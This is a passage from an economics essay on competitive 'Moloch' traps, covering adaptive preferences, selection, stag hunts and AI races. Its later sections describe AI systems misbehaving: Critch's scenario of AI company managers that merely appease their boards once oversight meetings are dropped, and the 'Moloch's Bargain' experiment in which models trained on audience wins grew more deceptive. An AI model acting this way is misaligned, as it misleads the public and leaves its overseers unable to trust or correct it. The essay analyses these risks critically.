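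Rivals can also push standards up. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its first, and several laws now build on them. But a company gives up much less by copying a framework than by pausing, so we can't infer from this whether any of the 12 would give up a lead for safety.

Anthropic's policy commits it to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its serious competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. In both cases Anthropic gives up relatively little by waiting. It does not promise to wait in a close race against careless rivals, which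 is when the leader in Armstrong and his co-authors' model takes the fewest precautions.

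## When competition changes what people value

In the traps described so far, people still want what they gave up. The fish farmers would still like a clean lake, and the managers of a company that loosens a safety commitment because of its rivals may care about safety as much as they ever did. But competition may also change what people want. If everyone in a race stops caring about what they sacrificed, it is hard to say whether they have lost anything an economist could measure.

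### Three people who work on Sundays

Imagine ten people who sell insurance in the same office, each of whom originally values a free Sunday at $160. Whatever the others do, anyone who works on a Sunday earns an extra $200 in commission. But most of that comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from a colleague, so if all ten work, each earns only $60 more than if none did. They all work, and each gives up a Sunday worth $160 for $60. (Suppose that nobody outside the office gains or loses.)

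Anna still wants her Sundays as much as before, but can't afford to take them off. Ben learned at his job interview that everyone worked Sundays. He wanted to fit in and didn't want to spend years regretting what he was missing, so by his first day he had talked himself out of caring. Clara arrived wanting her Sundays, but after five years of working them she has lost touch with the friends she used to see. Ben and Clara now value a free Sunday at only $40.

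If the office banned Sunday work, everyone would get the day back and lose $60.

| | A free Sunday was worth | It is now worth | Effect of a ban, by earlier preferences | Effect of a ban, by current preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $160 | $160 | gains $100 | gains $100 |
| Ben | $160 | $40 | gains $100 | loses $20 |
| Clara | $160 | $40 | gains $100 | loses $20 |

The test of Pareto efficiency relies on people's own preferences, so it has to assume a fixed set of people whose preferences do not change. If all ten were like Anna, Sunday work would clearly be inefficient, because a ban would make everyone better off. If all ten had become like Clara, Sunday work would be inefficient by their old preferences and efficient by their new ones.

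Ben's loss is even easier to miss than Clara's. An economist who recorded everyone's preferences on their first day at work would find that Clara valued a Sunday at $160 and Ben at $40. Ben has never acted against his values at work, so his behavior there doesn't show that he gave anything up.

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, traces the assumption of fixed preferences to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to imagine people springing from the earth fully grown, like mushrooms. He thinks the assumption is unrealistic but has advantages, because it gives economists a common framework and discourages governments from trying to engineer people's minds.

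### When people keep their values

Economists disagree about how much competition affects people like Anna, whose values stay the same. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, treats ethical conduct as something people buy more of when they are richer. If one shirt maker hires children, its costs fall, and competition pushes down the price of shirts. A rival who would rather not hire children now earns less, and so is willing to give up less money to avoid it. If profits were already thin, the rival must hire children too or close. An importer who bribes customs officers to cut a tariff can undercut an honest importer in the same way. Shleifer finds similar pressures behind high executive pay, manipulated company earnings and the commercial ventures of universities, and none of these cases requires unusual greed or a change in values.

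Dewatripont and Tirole (2024), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose that hiring adults instead of children adds $1 to the cost of a shirt, that customers don't care either way, and that the owner would pay $1.50 a shirt to avoid child labour. Whatever price she charges and however many shirts she sells, hiring adults is worth more to her than it costs. Tougher competition lowers her profits but doesn't change this comparison. More generally, a firm chooses the level of ethical conduct a at which

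αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Here W′ is the good that slightly more ethical conduct does per unit sold, α is the weight the owner gives to that good, and c′ is how much the conduct adds to the cost of a unit. The last term, φ′, is how much the firm must cut its price to keep customers who prefer the less ethical product, such as patients who want opioids they don't need. (It is negative if customers prefer the more ethical one.) The strength of competition doesn't appear in the equation. When customers can switch easily, an ethical firm loses more of those who prefer the less ethical product, but competition also lowers the profit it loses with each sale, and the two effects cancel out.

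The result depends on three conditions. The owner must care about consequences in proportion to how much she sells. An owner who only wants to avoid employing children herself, and would pay up to $1,000 a week to do so, hires adults if she sells 900 shirts a week but children if she sells 1,100. The extra cost of behaving well must also be proportional to output, and the firm must be free to change its price. Doctors whose fees are fixed can't attract patients by charging less, so more competition may lead them to prescribe more freely.

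A firm also loses that freedom when it can't cut its price without making a loss. If rivals push the price of a shirt 20 cents below what it costs to make one with adult labour, the owner would still rather lose 20 cents a shirt than hire children, but she can't sustain that loss for long. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore suggest that non-profits and highly ethical firms may need protection from intense competition. Alexander's garment maker, who runs his sweatshop at minimal profit, is in much the same position.

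The two papers also differ on whether owners value an extra dollar more as their profits shrink. Shleifer's owner does, while in Dewatripont and Tirole's model an extra dollar matters as much to a rich owner as to a poor one. Shleifer's view seems more plausible for firms struggling to survive. For firms with comfortable profits, Dewatripont and Tirole's result is a good reason to doubt an owner who blames bad behaviour on competition.

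Neither explanation of bad conduct involves a change in values. Dewatripont and Tirole explicitly assume that markets don't change people's underlying preferences. So standard theory can explain why Anna gives up her Sundays and what she loses, but these two papers don't help explain Ben's and Clara's cases.

### Attempts to repair the standard

Neither people's earlier preferences nor their latest ones are a reliable standard for judging such a change. People lose prejudices as well as good values, and Shleifer points out that racism has been the dominant ethic in some times and places. A rule that always favoured earlier preferences would count the decline of racism as a loss to former racists. If the latest preferences always counted instead, any harm would stop counting as soon as people got used to it.

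The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker tried to find a ranking that doesn't depend on the date. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he assumes that people value their actual situation more highly than they would if they were living differently. He compares Clara's old life with her new one indirectly, by checking whether she could get from one to the other through changes that each looked like an improvement to her at the time. If such changes can never lead her back to where she began, and some technical conditions hold, they produce a consistent ranking of every situation she could be in.

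Suppose a free hour on Sunday is worth $20 to Clara when she has eight of them, and its value falls evenly to $5 as she gets used to having none. She would want $160 to give up the whole day at once, but only about $100 to give it up a few minutes at a time, with time to adjust in between. The ranking therefore places a free Sunday above Sunday work that pays $60, even though Clara, now used to having no free hours, would choose the work.

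This seems to capture what she has lost. But if Sunday work paid $120, the ranking would place it above a free Sunday, even though Clara would have refused that offer on her first day. Under this repair, the slow erosion of a value can therefore count as progress, provided each step pays enough by standards that are themselves falling. The repair also fails for restless people, who want free time when they are busy and work when they are idle, because a series of apparent improvements can return them to where they started. Von Weizsäcker (2013) accepts this limit in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* and holds that welfare economics can cope with changing preferences only if they are adaptive.

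The philosopher Jon Elster, writing in 1982, was more interested in how a preference arises. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and argued that the fox's new taste isn't a reliable guide to its welfare. On this view, Ben's indifference to Sundays counts if he cultivated it on purpose, but not if it formed without his noticing, to spare him regret. To apply the distinction, we would need to know a lot about Ben's inner life. Even if we ignored his current preference, we would still have to choose another to replace it. If Bowles is right that we pick up preferences much as we pick up an accent, most ordinary tastes might also fail the test.

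Bowles wants to widen the idea of market failure to include the effects of economic institutions on preferences. Institutions can make people act against their values, and the discomfort may lead people to change those values. In an example Bowles takes from the psychologist Leon Festinger, a factory worker who becomes a foreman soon adopts the opinions of other foremen. People also conform to those around them. Bowles cites a study of African tribes in which farmers in a mainly herding tribe valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes.

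These changes can affect other people. Honest people benefit strangers who don't pay them for it, so an economy that makes people less honest does harm that prices don't reflect. That makes the loss of honesty a market failure in a fairly ordinary sense. But this argument doesn't cover values that matter only to the person who holds them, as valuing free Sundays might. Bowles also acknowledges that anyone who wants institutions to encourage some preferences over others must address the liberal reluctance to rank people's aims.

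Some philosophers and economists would replace actual preferences with something else. John Harsanyi proposed judging people's welfare by what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. This helps if Clara has forgotten how much she enjoyed her Sundays, but not if she remembers and still prefers the money. She might well say that she is better informed than she was on her first day, because she has now tried both.

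Others hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, a view that the philosopher Derek Parfit called an objective list theory. If friendship is on the list, Clara has lost something, whatever she thinks. This view gives the clearest verdict, but somebody has to write the list and defend it to people who disagree. Economists adopted the Pareto standard largely to avoid doing that.

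### Pricing a value that people are losing

A defender of standard theory could try to avoid these repairs by treating the loss as an externality that falls on those who still hold the value. Each person who works on a Sunday takes $140 in commission from colleagues, the same kind of harm that rivals in a contest do to each other. The office could charge $140 for each Sunday worked and divide the proceeds equally among the ten. After getting back their own share of the charge, each person would gain $74 by working. Those who value a free Sunday at $160 would stay at home, those who value it at $40 would go on working, and everyone would be better off than when all ten worked, without anyone having to decide what Ben and Clara ought to want.

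However, the total gain from this arrangement is $100 for each person who still wants Sundays off. That is $1,000 if all ten do, $300 if three do, and nothing if none do. All ten were working every Sunday in each case, so the measured problem gets smaller only because more people have stopped wanting Sundays off.

Other people may still have a claim after all ten have changed. Clara's mother might pay to see her on Sundays, though Arrow was uneasy about counting everyone's feelings about how other people live. And if the salespeople had stopped minding lies rather than Sunday work, their customers would lose money whether or not they cared about honesty for its own sake. But if everyone who held the value has stopped caring, nobody else misses it, and its loss does no other harm, there is nobody to compensate. Clara herself doesn't think she has lost anything. She could have asked for compensation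 when she took the job, but only if she had foreseen how she would change.

### Do markets erode morals?

How much this matters depends on how often competition changes people's values. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published in *Science* in 2013. They used surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise have died, and kept alive the ones that participants saved. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less. Another 72 people bargained in buyer-seller pairs over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72% of the sellers accepted €10 or less at least once. The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reports that in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76%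 and the average price fell to €5.10.

The low price doesn't show that the average person cared less about the mice, because people who object may refuse to trade. When Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2018) ran experimental markets in which trade harmed a third party, moral behaviour reduced the volume of trade.

Falk told a newspaper that people in markets "break their own moral standards". If so, they still have those standards, which makes them more like Anna than Clara. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) similarly objected that the phrase "markets erode morals" implies a lasting change that the experiments couldn't show.

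The comparison was also flawed because people outside the market had decided once, while the pairs had bargained ten times. Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, therefore varied separately whether participants decided in a market and how many rounds they completed. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough to pay for an operation for a leprosy patient in India. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

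| | Outside a market | In a market |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds | 69.4% | 74.5% |

The market made no statistically significant difference in either row, but repetition greatly increased the share of people willing to take the money. Part of the increase arises because the ten-round figures count each person's least scrupulous choice, and ten rounds give people ten chances to give in. When the researchers used each person's median choice instead, the share was still about 57%, with or without a market. People probably weren't becoming less moral over time, because the share willing to take the money in a given round stayed roughly stable.

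Bartling and colleagues say they have not shown that markets never erode morals. An earlier experiment, reported in Carpenter's *Endogenous Social Preferences* (2005), found that market competition made participants less concerned about others. But the main evidence for the popular claim that markets erode morals looks much weaker than it did in 2013.

The mouse and leprosy experiments also didn't test how people behaved after they left the market. Bowles argues that a change in behaviour reveals a change in preferences only if it carries over to other situations. He reviews two studies that come closer to testing this. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974 and found that those whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and politics. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five play a public goods game, some under special rules that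 made contributing the selfish choice. When everyone then played the ordinary game, people who had played under the special rules contributed less than the others, at least in groups that had been able to talk. Both studies suggest that people carry habits from one setting into another, but they examined job design and a system of rewards, so neither shows that competition has this effect.

The explanation claim is therefore right about people like Anna, who keep their values but can't afford to act on them. It is only half right about Ben and Clara. Standard theory explains why they work on Sundays, and economists can model how their tastes change. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* does this for people whose attitudes to risk depend on their exposure to risky markets. But economists can't use the theory to work out what Ben and Clara have lost until somebody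 decides which set of their preferences to count, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over the other. Nobody yet knows how many real traps have this problem, because researchers have hardly tested whether competition changes people's values permanently.

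## When competition replaces the people who hold a value

The insurance office could also lose its free Sundays without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a new colleague, Dora, refuses to work on Sundays. She misses her sales target and leaves, and the manager replaces her with someone who never cared about Sundays. After a few such replacements, nobody in the office wants a free Sunday, although Dora still wants hers and her successors gave up nothing they valued.

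This is selection, in which a population changes because some members grow or survive while others shrink or disappear. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has a choice and a reason to defect. Under selection, a value can vanish even if nobody ever faces that choice.

### The rats

In Alexander's example, rats live on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. When the population reaches ten thousand, food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art. This can happen even if only the sect's founders chose to give up art, because their descendants are born into the sect.

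Suppose the artists grow by 2% a generation and the foragers by 3%, starting from equal numbers. After t generations the artists' share of the population is

1.02ᵗ / (1.02ᵗ + 1.03ᵗ)

The table also shows how many artists there would be if 100 started with unlimited room, and how many if the island were already full and hunger killed the same proportion of both groups.

| Generations | Artists' share | Artists with unlimited room | Artists on an island that holds 10,000 |
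|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 27% | 724 | 2,738 |
| 300 | 5% | about 38,000 | 508 |
| 1,000 | 0.006% | about 40 billion | fewer than 1 |

With unlimited room, the artists become a tiny minority even though there are more of them than ever, whereas on the full island they die out. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) distinguishes these two senses of being outcompeted. He thinks even the milder one would be a disaster, because the fast growers use up resources that the others would have put to better use.

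### Selection among firms

Economists have long applied similar reasoning to companies. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, although no traveller has changed route. Similarly, profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do. An economist can therefore predict that the typical firm will change without predicting that any particular firm will.

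Blume and Easley (2007) note in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models instead assume very rational firms that maximize profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Alchian's argument doesn't need that assumption, and it supports the explanation claim by showing how decent employers could vanish from the shirt trade even if none of them became less decent.

Alchian's account also suggests limits to the process. To survive, a firm needs only some profit, not the maximum, and has to beat only its actual rivals. If every shirt maker pays well, none of them will be driven out for paying well until a competitor arrives who pays less. Luck also affects which firms survive. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the score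 is level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So if a ruthless company has lasted a century, we can't infer that it survived because it was ruthless.

### What the argument needs

Alexander concludes that competition will eventually remove every value that someone can trade for an advantage. The argument for any single value has four premises.

1. Variation: some members of the population lack the value, or somebody without it will turn up.
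2. Inheritance: successors resemble the members they come from, whether they are children, copies or imitators.
3. Cost: holding the value slows growth or makes survival less likely.
4. Strong competition: rivals need the same limited resources, nothing shelters the slower ones, and the contest lasts long enough for small differences to add up.

If all four conditions hold, the value's share of the population falls towards zero. Alexander's conclusion requires them to hold for every value that doesn't help its holders survive, which is a much larger claim.

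How long competition takes to replace the people who hold a value depends on how much the value slows their growth. If it lowers growth by a small fraction c per generation, their share falls from a half to 1% in about 4.6/c generations. That is roughly 460 generations if c is 1%, and 46,000 if c is 0.01%. At about 25 years per human generation, 46,000 generations is more than a million years.

Bostrom describes a future in which the process could go much faster. People upload their minds to computers and begin to buy skills from specialist software, starting with arithmetic and ending with decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals outcompete those who insist on doing their own thinking. The result might be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery.

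Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he argues that today's comfort is weak evidence about the long run, because people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support and human children take many years to grow up. Minds that could copy themselves might double their numbers in days. Average income would then fall until most of them could barely afford to exist.

### Cures that wear off

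Jonah Wilberg has argued on LessWrong that some familiar solutions to collective action problems fail under selection. One is persuading people to care more about each other. If a campaign on the island converted enough foragers to bring the artists from 27% back to 50%, they would be down to 27% again 100 generations later, because persuasion changes how many artists there are but not how fast their numbers grow.

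Wilberg accepts that changing the payoffs would work in principle, but thinks it would have to happen across the whole system at once. That seems too pessimistic, because a tax that reduced the foragers' growth by one percentage point would stop the decline wherever it applied. Bostrom similarly proposes a tax on outsourcing and a subsidy for minds worth preserving in the case of the uploaded minds. This standard remedy can still work under selection.

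But an island that taxes foraging may grow more slowly than one that doesn't, and selection then starts again between islands. Bostrom therefore thinks that only a "singleton" could control evolution permanently. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which might be a democratic world government, a lasting alliance or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. His conclusion depends on the same four premises, so a local rule can last a long time if the islands don't compete for the same resources or if the tax costs very little.

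Selection can also favour cooperation. *Unpacking Jonah Wilberg's Goddess of Everything Else*, a reply to Wilberg, points to repeated dealings and to kinship. The two firms that could keep or sacrifice a costly value show how kinship works, if we treat their payoffs as numbers of offspring. When partners meet at random, those who sacrifice the value always do better by 1. Now suppose that a fraction r of everyone's meetings are with their own type and the rest are random. The keepers' advantage becomes

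r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1

so they spread if r is more than a half. Firms that choose their partners carefully could get the same benefit. But this works only if the gains from cooperation go mostly to other cooperators. A developer that avoids causing a global catastrophe protects its careless rivals as much as its careful ones.

### Who is worse off?

A thousand generations after the first forager, ten thousand rats live on the island and none makes art. If the artists had survived, different rats would have met and mated, and none of the present ten thousand would exist. Pareto's test compares how the same individuals fare in two outcomes, so the comparison has no meaning here, and the outcome is neither efficient nor inefficient.

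In 2007 Mikhail Golosov, Larry Jones and Michèle Tertilt proposed two versions of the test for populations whose size can vary. One counts only the people who are alive in both outcomes, which on the island would leave just the founders. The other also counts people who might never be born, so someone has to decide how good or bad it is for them not to exist. As with Clara, the theory doesn't supply that value judgement.

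The same problem affects Alexander's case of agriculture, where farming tribes displaced hunter-gatherers who may have lived better. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. The farmers plainly wrong the foragers they drive out, and property rights would have protected those foragers. It is harder to say whether the valley is better off afterwards. If a forager's life is worth 10 on some scale and a farmer's is worth 2, the valley's total welfare rises from 1,000 to 2,000 while the average falls by four-fifths. We can't use market failure theory to decide whether the total or the average matters.

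Cancer is easier to judge because the patient is there throughout and is clearly worse off. It works purely by selection, since cells don't choose anything. Lineages that divide faster take over, and lineages within a tumour may compete in turn. Cancer also shows that selection at one level can restrain selection at another, because animals whose bodies suppressed cancerous cells left more descendants.

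Standard theory still explains much about the founders. If the first artists want there to be art in a thousand generations, its survival is a public good for them, and each will leave the effort to the others. Bostrom gives this as one of three reasons why a free market might not protect the kinds of life we value. Another is that powerful rivals might rob those who hold the value, which is also a standard failure, this time of property rights. The third is that descendants may not share their ancestors' values, and then there may be no failure that an economist could name. So the classification claim is right about the founders' generation, but once they are dead, the loss goes against nobody's preferences.

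### Is competition strong enough?

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through all fourteen of Alexander's cases and finds that the world mostly doesn't match them. Few employers pay only the minimum wage, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and most people die of something other than cancer. Foragers never quite died out, and farming worked out in the end, though Mowshowitz judges this as a descendant of the farmers. He argues that people who despair are assuming something close to perfect competition, in which anyone who won't make a sacrifice for an advantage loses to someone who will. The sequel, *Perfect Competition*, gives a short proof that competition is imperfect, since perfect competition would destroy all value and value remains.

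The proof is valid, but it concerns the past. A visitor to the island after 100 generations would find that more than a quarter of the rats were artists and might conclude that art was safe. The list of cases is better evidence, because some of these competitions have gone on for centuries without reaching the bottom. The list is evidence against any claim that competition is already ruining everything. Zvi concedes that the reply is inadequate against artificial general intelligence (AGI) or any similarly powerful process.

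Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the long-run future, has a reply that would apply even then. He imagines two civilizations spreading through space from nearby stars. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives and the other only wants to spread. The first can expand just as fast if it waits until it has reached the farthest galaxies it ever will before it starts creating happy lives. Its probes would have to carry a few extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion, or a hundredth of a light year over ten billion light years.

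This disputes the premise about cost, and Shulman also disputes two others. He argues that error-correcting codes would let machines copy their goals almost perfectly, so there would be little variation. And because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the competition would end before tiny differences had time to add up.

The economist Robin Hanson agreed that the strategy could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. It is a strong reply for values that can wait, but art, friendship and free Sundays are harder to postpone. If the rats gave up art for 300 generations to keep pace with the foragers, their descendants might enjoy it eventually, but 300 generations would have lived without it.

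### Would companies run by AI still serve their owners?

In 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, published a story about competition between automated companies. Boards of directors hand over management to AI systems, and the most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than the rest. These companies trade more and more with one another, until together they can run without human input. The boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. In the end, industry uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

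Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, asked why the owners would lose out. An AI manager loyal to its shareholders would also automate, trade and invest as fast as it could, so competition explains why companies would produce so much, but not why none of the proceeds would reach the owners. If oxygen were running out, a loyal manager should work as hard to secure it as to build another factory. It could at least tell the board what was happening.

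Critch answered that the boards would have made this harder themselves. At first each board meets its AI manager regularly to correct what the manager is doing. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the manager to stop holding them, even if the manager warns that it will drift away from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Critch called this a bargaining failure and said he should have made it clearer in the story.

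Christiano replied that an AI which serves its owners only while they are checking is misaligned in the ordinary sense, so the remedy is better AI. This is correct but incomplete. If the managers were perfectly loyal, the boards could safely skip the meetings and there would be no trap. But while loyalty is imperfect and checking takes time, each board has a reason to check less than all of them would like. The disaster happens only when the technical fault and the competition are both present, so fixing either would help.

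They also disagreed about selection. Critch feared that people who care only about growth would gradually outcompete those who also care about human life. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. By his estimate, if everyone else saves 99% of their resources and you save 95%, your share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (If growth is simply proportional to the savings rate, your share falls by only about a third.) Critch suggested that groups devoted to growth would cooperate unusually well because they want the same simple thing. Christiano objected that American and Chinese manufacturers who both want to maximize output are still rivals, and that a firm that gave away its discoveries would lose ground.

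Shulman sided with Christiano. He argued that a handful of governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and that honest AI advisers would warn them that they were about to die, which should be enough to make them bargain. Critch still gave at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between societies would lead to human extinction this century.

Critch concedes the classification claim for this story when he calls the problem a bargaining failure. The boards all prefer an outcome that none can reach alone, which is an ordinary collective action problem. He doesn't concede the remedy claim, because the story depends on the boards being unable to make or enforce a deal. A bargaining failure also requires parties who would gain from a bargain. If growth-minded people slowly replaced the directors who worried about oversight, the boards might stop wanting an agreement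 at all. That change would go beyond a failed bargain, but it is also where Critch's argument is weakest, because he doesn't show that caring about people puts a company at enough of a disadvantage to matter.

### Selection in training and in institutions

Language Log remarks that the evolutionary forces in Alexander's essay apply to AI agents exactly as they do to people. *Moloch's Bargain* (Batu El and James Zou, 2025) measured what an AI system may lose when only success counts. In the experiment, small language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience, played by a language model taking the part of different people, chose between competing messages, and the researchers trained the models on its choices. The paper's headline results follow.

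| Task | Gain from training | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. Nobody decided that lying would help, but the winning messages shaped the next version of the model, and some of them won by being false. The competitive disadvantage of honesty here was clearly larger than one part in a trillion.

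Still, the audience was simulated, and real customers may punish a seller who deceives them. The percentages are also relative, so disinformation that almost tripled may have been rare to begin with. A monopolist who wanted to sell more could train a model the same way, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm depends on competition. Either way, deceptive marketing is an ordinary problem of unequal information for the customers.

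*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies a similar argument to whole institutions. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because these institutions have needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, competition pushes each institution to rely on people less, and people lose the influence that came from being needed, even if no AI system seeks or seizes power. The losses reinforce one another, since a company that no longer needs workers can still lobby a government that no longer needs their taxes.

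Christiano's reply to Critch is less reassuring here, because loyal AI managers would protect shareholders, and most people own few shares and live mainly on their wages. His arithmetic is more reassuring. If looking after its citizens slowed a country's growth rate by 1%, the country would still have grown about 9,100-fold by the time a ruthless rival had grown 10,000-fold. A country could therefore go on looking after people for a very long time without falling far behind. The more immediate danger is that those in charge might choose to stop once nobody else had the power to make them continue.

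## Traps with more than one equilibrium

On the rats' island, the artists lose ground whatever anyone believes. Some other traps last only because people expect them to. If everyone expected the others to stop, each would want to stop too. Game theorists call this a coordination game, which has at least two Nash equilibria. People's expectations of one another determine which one they reach.

### The stag hunt

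Two hunters, A and B, each decide whether to hunt a stag or hares. They can catch the stag only together, for a payoff of 4 each. Either can catch hares alone, for a payoff of 3. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B hunts the stag | B hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hares** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, both hunters go after the stag if each expects the other to, and both hunt hares if each expects the other to do that. In either case, neither can do better by changing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player would abandon the stag even if the other kept chasing it.

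The stag equilibrium is payoff dominant, which means that both hunters prefer it, but hunting the stag is riskier than hunting hares. A hunter who thinks the other will join with probability p expects 4p from the stag and 3 from hares, so the stag is worth trying only if p is at least 75%. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the chance at 50%, should hunt hares. In a symmetrical two-player game like this one, the equilibrium in which both players make the best choice at even odds is called risk dominant. If hares were worth only 1, a 25% chance would be enough, and the stag equilibrium would be both payoff dominant and risk dominant.

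Larger groups need more trust. If catching the stag took ten hunters, each would have to be about 97% sure of every other hunter, since the chance that all nine others joined the hunt would then be 0.97⁹, or about 76%.

### Shocks, journals and degrees

Alexander's country of electric shocks is a stag hunt with extreme payoffs rather than a prisoner's dilemma, since its citizens would stop obeying if they expected everyone else to. Suppose a citizen loses 10 units of utility from a day of shocks and 100,000 from being killed. Disobeying then makes sense only if the chance of enforcement is below one in ten thousand. A rule that everybody hates could survive because the shocks are overwhelmingly risk dominant, even though freedom is payoff dominant.

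The citizens may not gain much from discovering that they all loathe the rules, because each could still fear that the others would enforce the rules out of the same fear. A public announcement that enforcement ends tomorrow does more than a secret poll, because everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too.

Alexander's science example is less clear. No scientist gains by being the only one to adopt stricter statistics, but Alexander thinks each would adopt them if everyone else did. That is right if journals reject lax work once the standards are strict, because a scientist who cut corners would then gain nothing. But if a lax paper with a striking result could still get into a good journal, the scientists would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and someone would have to enforce the new standards permanently.

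Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes how several groups can hold such an equilibrium in place. Universities hire people who publish in prestigious journals, so scientists send their best work there, which keeps the journals prestigious. An editor who demanded that others first replicate each result would lose papers to rival journals. Yudkowsky finds it frustrating when a group is stuck in one stable state although a better state would also be stable, whereas failures to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma don't surprise him.

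Education can work in the same way. In Akerlof's town, half the workers produce $200 a day, half produce $100, and employers can't tell which are which. Suppose a degree costs an able worker the equivalent of $60 a day and a less able one $110. If employers pay graduates $200 and everyone else $100, able workers get degrees and are left with $140, while less able workers keep their $100 because a degree would leave them with $90. If nobody has a degree, everyone earns $150, and no able worker wants to be the first graduate, since even a wage of $200 would leave them with only $140. Both situations are therefore stable, and everyone prefers the one without degrees.

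This depends on the degree being all or nothing. If employers could ask for a short course that cost an able worker only $12, able workers would take it to stand out, and the rat race would begin again.

When a group is stuck in the worse of two equilibria, economists call it a coordination failure, so the classification claim holds for these cases. The explanation claim holds less well, because the theory identifies the stable outcomes, but we usually can't predict from the payoffs alone which one a group will reach. We also need to know the group's history and what its members believe about one another.

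### Getting to the better equilibrium

A small tax may change nothing. A tax of 1 on hares lowers the confidence a hunter needs in the other's coming for the stag from 75% to 50%, but two hunters who are sure the other will hunt hares will keep hunting hares and pay the tax. A tax above 3 would make both hunt the stag, and the tax could end after one season, because by then each would expect the other to come.

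A Pigouvian tax on hunting hares would be 4, because a hunter who deserts a stag hunt leaves the other worse off by 4. But that is the harm at the efficient outcome, where both hunt stag. An official who measured the harm while both were hunting hares would find none, because neither would be making the other worse off, and might conclude that no tax was needed.

Players can sometimes reach the better equilibrium just by talking. But in 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a hunter's promise to go after the stag is weak evidence of what he will do if he gains from the other hunter going after it either way. A hunter who plans to catch hares, for instance, may make the same promise so that more hares are left for him. A developer that intends to race has the same reason to encourage its rivals to slow down.

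In an assurance contract, each person promises to act only if enough others make the same promise, so nobody risks hunting the stag alone. In 2015 the editors of the linguistics journal *Lingua* resigned together and founded *Glossa*. An editor who had left alone would have had no journal to edit. Stag hunters have no reason to break such a contract once enough others have joined, but the fish farmers would also need a court or an inspector, because each owner would still save $299 a month by breaking it.

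### Does a bigger danger stop an AI race?

If an AI race is a stag hunt, the developers or countries in it could stop without being forced. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, challenges the usual assumption that racing is the best choice whatever the others do. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race between states a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the technology, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

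*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the size of the danger determines which game two rival countries are playing. Each country chooses a cautious or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that a country that accelerates against a cautious rival has a 75% chance of being first. If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of c from misuse, war or loss of control. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

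| | The other is cautious | The other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
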